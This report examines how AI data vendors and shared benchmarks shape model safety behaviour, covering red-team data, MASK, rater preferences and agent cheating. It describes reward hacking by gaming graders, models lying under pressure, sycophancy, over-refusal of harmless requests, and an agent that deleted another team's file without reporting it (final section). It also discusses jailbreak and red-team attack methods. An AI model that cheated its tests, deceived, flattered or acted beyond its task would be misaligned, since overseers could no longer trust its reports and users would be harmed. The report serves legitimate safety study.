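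Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A seller would need four or five non-exclusive customers to earn as much as from one exclusive customer. This suggests that sellers expect to sell a typical non-exclusive task several times, though developers may also pay extra to keep a good task from their rivals. A developer that takes the cheaper deal accepts that competitors may train on the same task.

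Developers that build environments themselves keep their plans private and avoid paying a vendor's profit margin. In some fields, such as AI research, they also know more than a vendor would. Vendors have an advantage when a developer needs many tasks quickly, because they already have the workers.

### Why a small share can still matter

Even at these proportions, purchased safety work could have a substantial effect. In the Llama 2 experiment, Meta's researchers kept the helpfulness data fixed and trained six models with 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the safety data. With more safety data, the models handled dangerous prompts much better, while average helpfulness stayed the same. Even the full amount of safety data made up only a tenth of the mixture. False refusals also increased. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more common on harmless requests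 that sounded dangerous, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. One weakness of the experiment is that Meta scored the models with its own reward models, so the results partly show that the chatbots had learned what Meta's raters liked.

Quality ratings can affect safety even when raters aren't asked about it. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested whether it could pick the better of two answers to safety-related prompts. It was right 92.8% of the time. The same underlying model scored 81.2% after training on Anthropic's data, which did cover harmlessness. The researchers hadn't expected this and suggested that helpful answers also tend to be safe. That can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model trained on the original HelpSteer, which came from the same vendor and rated the same five qualities, scored only 56.8%, compared with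 50% for guessing. HelpSteer2 had more raters per answer, more varied answers, and prompts from real ChatGPT users, any of which could explain the difference. A developer that orders only quality ratings may therefore unintentionally change how its model handles safety, by an amount that is hard to predict.

The newer products raise a different safety problem called reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to satisfy the grader without doing the task. For example, a model that is supposed to fix a bug might find the repair in a later version of the software and copy it. If the grader gives it full marks, training makes the model more likely to cheat again. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

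The buyers' main motive is probably commercial, since a model that fakes its results is less useful for programming. By one estimate, developers also spend about $2,400 on computing for each task, often more than the task itself costs, and a faulty grader wastes that money. But a model that has learned to deceive its graders is also a more serious safety problem than a badly worded refusal. When a vendor sells the same environment to several developers, a loophole in the grader could teach all of their models the same way to cheat, which a careful grader could prevent. Vendors could therefore spread a safety practice even if nobody ordered safety work. The interviews don't establish that this has happened, and developers that test their purchases closely would catch at least some of the loopholes first.

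## Red-team data and safety tests that vendors supplied to several developers

Vendors' safety work reaches developers as red-team data that a client buys for its own use, public datasets that anyone can train on, and tests that outsiders can run on many companies' models. Public datasets and shared tests can reach the most rivals, so they are the most likely sources of a common safety practice. But in the best-documented case of rivals reusing red-team data, a developer rather than a vendor published the data, and the clearest case of a vendor's test affecting a developer's release rules involves only xAI.

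### Red-team data sold to one client

Private red-team data are the hardest to trace. TELUS Digital's *Data solutions that power AGI and GenAI*, a sales page, describes native speakers who wrote and checked 40,000 prompts meant to test a model's safeguards in several languages. Surge AI lists research with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on its website. A vendor would be unlikely to advertise that it had given one client's attack prompts to another, because prompts that break a model reveal its weaknesses.

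Red teamers can still remember what worked and try it on the next client's model. How much this helps depends on whether the models share weaknesses. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a safety test for chatbots, reports early results from the testing company PRISM Eval. Its software raised the success rate of attacks from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment, but techniques that worked on one model often worked less well on others. Red teamers may therefore carry testing methods from client to client more than they carry defenses.

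### Anthropic's public dataset

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) shows how attack data can spread without a vendor. The researchers recruited 324 American workers, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. The workers chose their own topics for trying to make a chatbot misbehave and rated their success from 0 to 4 after each conversation.

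Reviewers often disagreed with the attackers' ratings. Three reviewers re-rated each of 1,000 conversations, and their agreement with the attackers was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Anthropic released 38,961 red-team attacks. The workers' pay came to at least $60,000, and the researchers estimated the full cost at ten times that or more, so the release gave small developers data they could hardly have afforded. The researchers knew that someone could use the attacks to train a harmful model. They consulted academics and people at three companies deploying language models, but wrote that they had decided largely on their own because the field had no shared norms for publishing such results. They hoped the release would help create those norms.

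Peking University's BeaverTails project took only questions from Anthropic's published data, while Meta also used the raters' judgments of harm to train Llama 2.

Anyone who reuses the attacks also inherits their gaps, so several developers that relied on this dataset alone could all have missed the same weaknesses in their models. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers saved time with a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. The researchers saw no attempts to get harmful computer code, and the dataset lacks a type of role-playing attack that Anthropic's own staff had found.

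### Scale AI's platform at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas attacked rival companies' chatbots on a platform that Scale AI had built. The organizers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants worked through set challenges, such as getting a model to claim that it was a licensed therapist. SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence organized the event, and there is no sign that Scale decided what counted as harm.

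The developers expected to learn from the results. Nvidia's *Strength in Numbers*, a blog post published before the event, predicted that "everyone gets smarter". KQED reported that the companies planned to use the data to make their systems safer, and Meta's head of engineering for responsible AI said the data would help Meta understand how models fail. CyberScoop wrote afterward that the event had exposed wide gaps in the safety systems of models on the market.

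Developers that did not take part in the event could also learn from it, because the findings report, which OODA Loop carried, called the conversations a "semi-public" dataset and directed readers to a copy on GitHub. None of these accounts identifies a model whose training changed as a result.

### The MASK honesty test

Scale AI had a much larger part in MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was designed to separate dishonesty from ignorance. A model that gives a wrong figure because it doesn't know the right one is inaccurate but hasn't lied.

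Suppose a prompt tells a model to write a press statement for a politician who would benefit if the US poverty rate in 2020 had been below 5%. The testers also ask the model about the rate three times in neutral terms, with further indirect questions to check that its answers are consistent. If it consistently puts the rate at about 11%, but its press statement says 4%, MASK counts a lie. If the statement avoids the subject, MASK counts an evasion, which doesn't hurt the honesty score:

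honesty score = 1 − (share of examples in which the model lies)

People wrote the pressure prompts because model-written ones had been poor and repetitive. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could complete only three tasks before staff reviewed their work. Another model judges the answers, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels in about 86% of the cases they checked.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from several developers and, in early 2025, listed rates of lying from 27% to 63%. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but tended to be less honest. The researchers concluded that developers' design choices and later training probably mattered more than a model's general ability, which would mean that a developer could improve its score.

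xAI adopted MASK as a condition of release. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) required its models to lie in less than half of MASK's cases. This was a lenient standard: eight of the ten models whose rates Ren and colleagues listed would have met it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK had almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe from a misaligned model. xAI (2025) kept the threshold in a revised framework that December.

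xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a lying rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI penalizes deception during training, using a model to judge how serious it is. But Grok 4 had already met the threshold, and xAI doesn't say that it introduced the penalties because of MASK.

xAI suggests that Grok 4.20 may have scored better because it follows instructions more closely. This is plausible, since Ren and colleagues made one small model about 12 percentage points more honest just by telling it to be honest. The same obedience had a cost. When the operator's instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 went along in 32% of test cases, twice the rate for Grok 4, and xAI blamed this on its better instruction-following. The better MASK score may therefore partly measure obedience.

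By June 2026, xAI had removed the explicit commitment to MASK from the loss-of-control section of its framework. That section refers only to "a set of benchmarks" and gives no maximum rate of lying (xAI, 2026).

### Scale's agreement with the US government

FedScoop reported that the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. The institute and Scale would design tests together, and a developer could test its model once with Scale and share the results with safety institutes in several countries. Under the terms Scale announced, developers could choose whether to take the tests and whether to share the results. The tests might cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, which are not directly related to refusals or harm. Scale did not name any developer that had agreed to take part.

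The institute planned to use the results to inform standards, so a vendor's tests could eventually influence what governments expect of every developer. The Trump administration later renamed the institute, which has continued to test models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes its expanding work with industry. Scale AI also signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute (Scale AI, 2025). These agreements cover how to measure models and leave training decisions to developers.

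### The suppliers behind AILuminate

AILuminate, the test that Ghosh and colleagues describe, has the most detailed shared definition of harm of any of these projects. MLCommons, a nonprofit that runs industry benchmarks, released it on December 4, 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). The test sends a chatbot 12,000 confidential prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and violations of privacy. A group of models judges the answers, and the chatbot receives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

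An open working group, whose contributors included staff from Google, Meta and Nvidia, chose the hazards by consensus, and vendors wrote the prompts. MLCommons considered more than 25 possible suppliers and hired three, including the data vendor Toloka. According to Toloka's *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*, the company wrote guidelines based on MLCommons' requirements, prepared 200 example prompts with experts, and used AI to generate more, which trained experts checked. In six weeks it had 12,000 prompts in English, along with French translations.

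MLCommons' contracts prohibit suppliers from licensing the prompts to anyone else. A developer that bought the same prompts could train on them and get a better grade without making its chatbot much safer. However, suppliers can still use what they learned when they work for other clients. One supplier, Toloka, sorts its prompts by subject, type of user, situation and style of request, and it ends its account by promoting this experience and offering to build safety tests for other customers. The method helps a client find failures, but the client can still decide what counts as a failure.

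The AILuminate test accepts medical, legal or financial advice if the answer includes a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is correct. A developer that trained toward the test would therefore teach its chatbot to add disclaimers. Surge's leaked guidance from July 2024 instead banned all medical advice, so vendors' safety work in those years was inconsistent.

MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round of grades because the public was most interested in them. Companies that sponsored the project could also have their models included. Ghosh and colleagues published their paper about three months after the test's release, too early to show whether the grades had affected how developers trained their models.

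### Whether developers train toward shared tests

One view is that a common test makes developers' practices more similar, because a developer that knows how others will measure its model will train the model to score well. MLCommons partly intends this. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* says the practice prompts are meant to help developers improve their systems, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that organizations study the best-scoring systems and align their priorities with those of the market leaders. But MLCommons also wants to prevent the easiest kind of improvement, so its license forbids training on the sample prompts, and a developer may not tune its model to refuse whole topics just to raise its grade.

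The opposing view is that a shared test shows differences between models without removing them. Two developers can get the same score in different ways. On MASK, one could train its model to tell a client the unwelcome truth while another trained its model to change the subject, and both would lower their rates of lying. Models can also differ widely and still meet a minimum standard. A model that lied 5% of the time and one that lied 45% of the time would both have met xAI's threshold for release.

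Private questions can reveal some training toward a test. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of MASK's examples and kept 500 private. If a new model lied in 10% of the public examples but 30% of the private ones, its developer had probably trained on the public set, and the improvement in honesty had not fully carried over to other questions. If both rates fell to 10%, the model's behavior would have changed more broadly. Even then, one would need to see similar changes at several developers before crediting the test with a common practice.

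So far the evidence favors the second view. These projects gave developers common ways to measure safety, but only xAI's use of MASK connects a vendor's test to a developer's rules for release, and the threshold xAI set didn't require Grok 4 to improve. xAI took more of its training practice from competitors' publications. It describes its method for teaching refusals as similar in spirit to OpenAI's deliberative alignment, and it audits its models with a tool based on Anthropic's Petri. xAI was also a Scale customer, but it could read these publications without sharing a vendor with its competitors.

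## Experiments on what raters' judgments pass on to a model

Most studies of what raters reward use public comparison datasets to find features that the preferred answers share. This method can show, for example, that raters liked long answers, but not that a model trained on their choices became long-winded. A few researchers have also trained or adjusted models on ratings, which gives better evidence that models learn raters' preferences.

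### Length and formatting

People tend to give longer answers higher ratings, even when they didn't set out to reward length. The most detailed evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which crowdworkers living in 35 countries talked with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote them. An answer that was one standard deviation longer (a typical difference between answers to one prompt) scored 5.6 points higher. The same increase in lists and headings added 1.9 points, while refusals and AI disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1.

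Before the conversations, participants said how much they cared about seven qualities of an answer. Safety averaged 81 out of 100 for importance, but cautionary phrases made almost no difference to the ratings. The survey didn't ask about length, but participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so raters whose guidelines mention only accuracy may still reward length.

Participants may have favored the longer answers because they were better. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model and still tended to favor the longer one, though by a smaller margin. The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, so the preference may not extend to much longer answers.

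Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, found that raters preferred structured formatting in several of the seven public datasets they analyzed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much the feature changed an answer's chance of winning, compared with an answer of the same length. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on answers from two chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the chance of winning by 48 points.

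About 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs to lists, so a model trained on judgments from a vendor whose raters came mostly from this minority would learn to favor paragraphs. But the preference for lists appears among both paid raters and LMArena's visitors, whom no vendor recruited, so two developers using different vendors could easily both end up with models that favor lists.

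### Why chatbots say "delve"

The word "delves" appeared about 0.2 times per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 and 14.4 times in 2024. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delves", that had spread quickly and that ChatGPT used far more than human scientists did. They found no sign that the words were especially frequent in any national variety of English, though most of their samples held only about a million words each. This result does not support the popular explanation that developers had hired raters in countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" was supposedly more common.

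They then compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one from before its chat training and one from after. All the abstracts were more predictable to the chat version, and the gain was larger for abstracts that ChatGPT had written. This fits the idea that models learned the words from human feedback, but chat training also included written examples, so the words could have come from those.

A direct test with 201 people in India was inconclusive. Participants chose between abstracts with and without words such as "delve" and showed no significant preference overall. They disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers had also had ChatGPT include the words, which probably made some of those abstracts worse.

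*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports a second experiment, in which Llama wrote hundreds of abstracts from the same notes. Juzek and Ward chose pairs of similar length in which one abstract had more of the words that Llama uses more often after its chat training. They recruited 400 people from the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, and participants preferred the version with more of these words in 52.4% of the 4,039 usable ratings. This preference is too small to notice by watching a rater work, but training on many thousands of comparisons could pick it up.

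The experiment still doesn't explain "delve", because the researchers had removed every abstract that contained one of the 21 notorious words. When the wordier abstract contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, even though that word's use had risen the most, from 0.6 to 51 per million. They may have learned to distrust that word too.

Neither experiment had a comparison group in Europe or North America, so the preference could come from where the participants live, their age or the task itself. Juzek and Ward suggest that people skimming unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. If they are right, any vendor that rushes its raters could produce the same habit.

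### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin by analyzing 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A statistical model using only these features predicted 71.3% of the raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the full text.

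Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers. Optimizing answers to score well with Claude 2's reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

A chatbot that agrees with a user who is right isn't being sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid before scoring how much the answers agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in data from LMArena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it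 was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

The datasets differed much more when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter. The gap in favor of the more agreeable answer was 23.4 points on LMArena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. So not every group of raters passes on a taste for flattery. But the datasets also differ in their tasks, prompts and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

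Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when raters' preferences make a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and every possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, take the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one, then average over the pairs:

B = average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

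If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters accurately, a positive B means the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average. A small amount of training will then make the chatbot agree more often. A negative B has the opposite effect.

B can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. The log odds are about 0.41 and −4.60, so B, their weighted average, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. A guideline that gets raters to reject the agreeing answer almost unanimously in the worst cases can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement in the rest.

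The effect also depends on the model that the developer starts with. If a share p of its answers agreed with the false belief before training, the share afterward is

new share = pw / (pw + 1 − p)

where w is how heavily training weights agreeing answers, on average, relative to correcting ones. With w at 1.5, a model that agreed 30% of the time would rise to 39%, but one that agreed 1% of the time would rise only to 1.5%. Two developers could buy identical ratings and end up with very different amounts of sycophancy.

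To see how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment didn't trace the scores back to particular raters.

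Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The developer usually decides whether raters judge their own prompts when it designs the task. Community Alignment's raters also started their own conversations but hardly favored agreement, so judging one's own prompts can't be enough to cause this preference.

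### Which raters reward refusals

Raters in different datasets gave opposite verdicts on refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in Anthropic's data, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Visitors there also voted against answers that avoided sexual descriptions. PRISM's participants disliked answers that took no position on controversial subjects, but also disliked firm opinions.

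These results fairly closely reflect what the raters were asked to do. Anthropic had workers judge harm in a separate task. LMArena lets visitors ask for what they want and vote for the answer they prefer, so a visitor who asks for something forbidden has an obvious reason to vote against a refusal.

Movva and colleagues also showed that a reward model learns these judgments. They trained one on LMArena's votes and tested whether it could pick the safe answer to dangerous prompts. It did so 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the 1,000 votes that most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal and retrained the model, and its accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss in mathematics or in following instructions.

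Only the votes had changed, so this is good evidence that ratings can pass refusal habits on to a reward model. It also shows that a developer can correct for its raters without replacing them. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected reward model.

### Whether it matters who the raters are

Raters' judgments of harm can be unstable even when the task stays the same. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When one person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One participant gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. These comparisons covered only three pairs of prompts and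 did not vary the raters' instructions.

Inconsistent raters also tended to see less harm, with ratings about 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

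If the pattern in PluriHarms holds for vendors' raters, a quality check that removes inconsistent raters could make several clients' harm ratings stricter without changing any client's rules. Screening raters by age, politics or other personal traits wouldn't have the same effect, because those traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

In the PRISM data, knowing who the rater was barely improved predictions of their ratings. Chen and colleagues predicted which of two answers a participant would rate higher, first from the features that participants in general liked and then with information about that person added. The personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model with no information about the individual improved it by 1.11 points. Participants did differ consistently in how much they rewarded length, but a typical person's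 six conversations were too few to measure that person's preference well. Like OpenAI's tests with new InstructGPT raters, this comparison can't detect a preference that a whole pool shares, so the small gain from personal information is only weak evidence against an influence from a vendor's workforce.

Researchers can measure the effect of guidelines by keeping the judge fixed and changing its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with an AI judge that scored a small Llama model's answers during training. Some rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and social harmony, and matching rubrics suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with the emphasizing rubrics wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions.

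| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Information about the individual rater | Prompts, answers and instructions | At most 0.13 points more accuracy in predicting choices |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Which raters counted | Prompts and rating scale | A different majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The values in an AI judge's rubric | The judge and the starting model | About 3 points more wrongful agreement |
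| Movva and colleagues | Up to 1,000 votes on refusals | All other votes and the starting model | Safety score up from 8.9% to 46.2% |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't show whether raters or guidelines matter more. None of these studies had the same two groups rate the same answers under two sets of guidelines. For blatantly harmful requests, guidelines probably matter more, since OpenAI and Anthropic got opposite judgments from raters by giving them opposite tasks. In less clear cases, where raters' judgments change with the wording of a prompt, the choice of raters could matter a good deal.

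The preferences raters can express also depend on the answers they see. PRISM and Community Alignment used the same wording to ask people to start conversations about their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's came from one model that had been prompted to express diverse values, so they differed more in content. A vendor's raters can't express a preference about refusals if neither answer is a refusal, and developers usually supply the answers from their own models.

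These studies show that ratings can pass style and refusal habits on to a model, but they don't identify a vendor as the source of either. Public datasets seldom contain the information needed to identify one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these datasets typically record the prompt, the answers, the choice and sometimes the rater's identity, but usually not what the rater worked on before.

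## Whether models from different developers behave alike

Chatbots from rival developers are quite similar in their style, their opinions and the mistakes they make. They differ much more in some kinds of safety behavior, especially in how often they cheat when working as agents. This is roughly what one would expect if vendors spread tastes more than rules. But several other causes would produce the same similarities, some of which appear in models whose developers aren't known to have used the main vendors.

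### Likeness in style and opinion

In an early study, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had five models review 742 books and compared the results with human reviews of the same books from Goodreads. A classifier scored how positive each review was on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was above 0.95 for only 2.8% of the books when humans wrote the reviews, compared with 82.1% when Meta's Llama-2-chat wrote them and 100% when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 did.

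Web text doesn't explain this cheerfulness. The base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, scored 5.9%, close to the human figure. Vicuna, which outside researchers made by training the base model on shared ChatGPT conversations, scored 44.7%. So a model can apparently pick up much of the habit from another company's chatbot, with no vendor involved. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing to RLHF, but Llama-2-chat was also trained on written examples, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two methods.

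Some of the narrowing was useful. On 100 easy programming problems, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet used a smaller range of algorithms than human programmers did, but their solutions were more than twice as accurate as the average human solution.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared models directly by having each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were with software that scores two texts near 1 if they are close in meaning and near 0 if they are unrelated. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise slim iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

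These scores are less striking than they look, because any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range. Some of the repetition is still real, because only 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests of single models.

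Nobody in this dispute has a human baseline, so it is hard to say whether models are unusually uniform. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but didn't use the answers, because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. About 80% of the metaphors for time from their own 15 models involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might do so just as often.

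Models also differ from one another to some extent. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers and picked out the 50 most alike, which typically came from about eight models. All 50 would have come from one model if each had an entirely distinct style, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would have come from about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

### Shared mistakes and shared flattery

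Two models will agree whenever both are right, so their mistakes are a better test of whether they behave alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

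Sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after adjusting for other traits such as accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In the 71-model set, agreement was about 5 points higher for each standard deviation of accuracy. Rivals' models may therefore become more alike just by improving, perhaps because the questions they still miss are misleading or have faulty answer keys. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several Claude models were confident in some of the same wrong answers. It lists flawed questions, common misconceptions and biases from shared training text as possible reasons, but the study had only 46 questions to compare.

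In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Flattery is also common across developers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. Their 2025 preprint of the same title lists GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, three Llama models, two from Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since the human rate on one set of prompts was zero.

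That set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models had to choose between two verdicts and took the poster's side 51% of the time, while choosing at random would have given 50%. The 51% is also an average across models, so the rates for individual models could be anywhere from near 0% to near 100%.

On 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or irresponsible actions, models endorsed the action in 47% of the answers that took a clear position. The median model took a clear position on only about 1,400 of the statements, so explicit endorsements probably made up only about a tenth of all answers, though some of the remaining answers implicitly went along with the user.

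Cheng and colleagues also give a reason flattery would spread without a common supplier. In their experiments, people rated flattering answers as better, trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on its own users' reactions would face the same pressure toward flattery as one that buys ratings from Surge.

### What developers' policies forbid

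Developers' written policies overlap a lot but are far from identical. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 16 policies from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The researchers read the policies and eight government documents line by line, identified 314 specific risks and grouped them into 45 broader categories. DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the categories. Most of the policies dealt with attacks on computer systems, but fewer than half explicitly discussed the risk of AI operating other systems unsafely without a person in charge.

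Policies on the same subject could differ in substance. OpenAI prohibited tailored medical, legal or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it. Google's policy for its open Gemma models prohibited practicing a profession without a license and making misleading claims of expertise, and the fields it named also included accounting and government services. Surge's leaked guidance from the same year barred all medical advice, so it matched neither client's public rules.

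Policies could differ even within one company. Meta's license for its Llama models described security and operational risks in more detail than the terms for its own chatbot, while DeepSeek's license was vaguer than the terms for its online platform. Law explains some of the variation between companies. DeepSeek had the widest coverage and was the only one of the nine to offer services in the European Union, the United States and China. Chinese regulators restrict subjects such as "subverting state power".

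These policies are weak evidence of how the models behave, because they govern how customers may use a product and don't describe what the model will refuse. *AIR 2024* warns that wide coverage doesn't indicate how much a company does to reduce the risks. A later benchmark, *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), used the same 314 categories to test models' safety.

### Why refusals and cheating need different tests

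A refusal test measures whether a model will help with a request it should refuse, and a single answer is often enough to judge. In a test of cheating, an agent is given a legitimate task and judged on how it completes it over many steps. A model could refuse every question about nerve gas and still delete another team's files to finish a job.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes results for 54 models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. Single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both models are supposed to refuse such requests, so the gap mostly reflects how well their safeguards resist attack rather than a difference in the developers' rules. The score also doesn't count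 harmless chemistry questions that a model wrongly refuses, so it can't show whether developers agree on borderline requests, where a vendor's habits would matter most.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test of cheating in 20 models. Each model worked through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of every variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Tampering with the scoring program also counted as cheating.

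GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all reportedly clients of Surge and Mercor, but their models still cheated at very different rates.

Google's two models differ by about 55 percentage points, while Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra differ by only about 7. A developer's choices for a particular model therefore seem to matter more than which suppliers it uses. Google may have bought different environments for the two models, but it could also have changed its own training or checked its graders more carefully.

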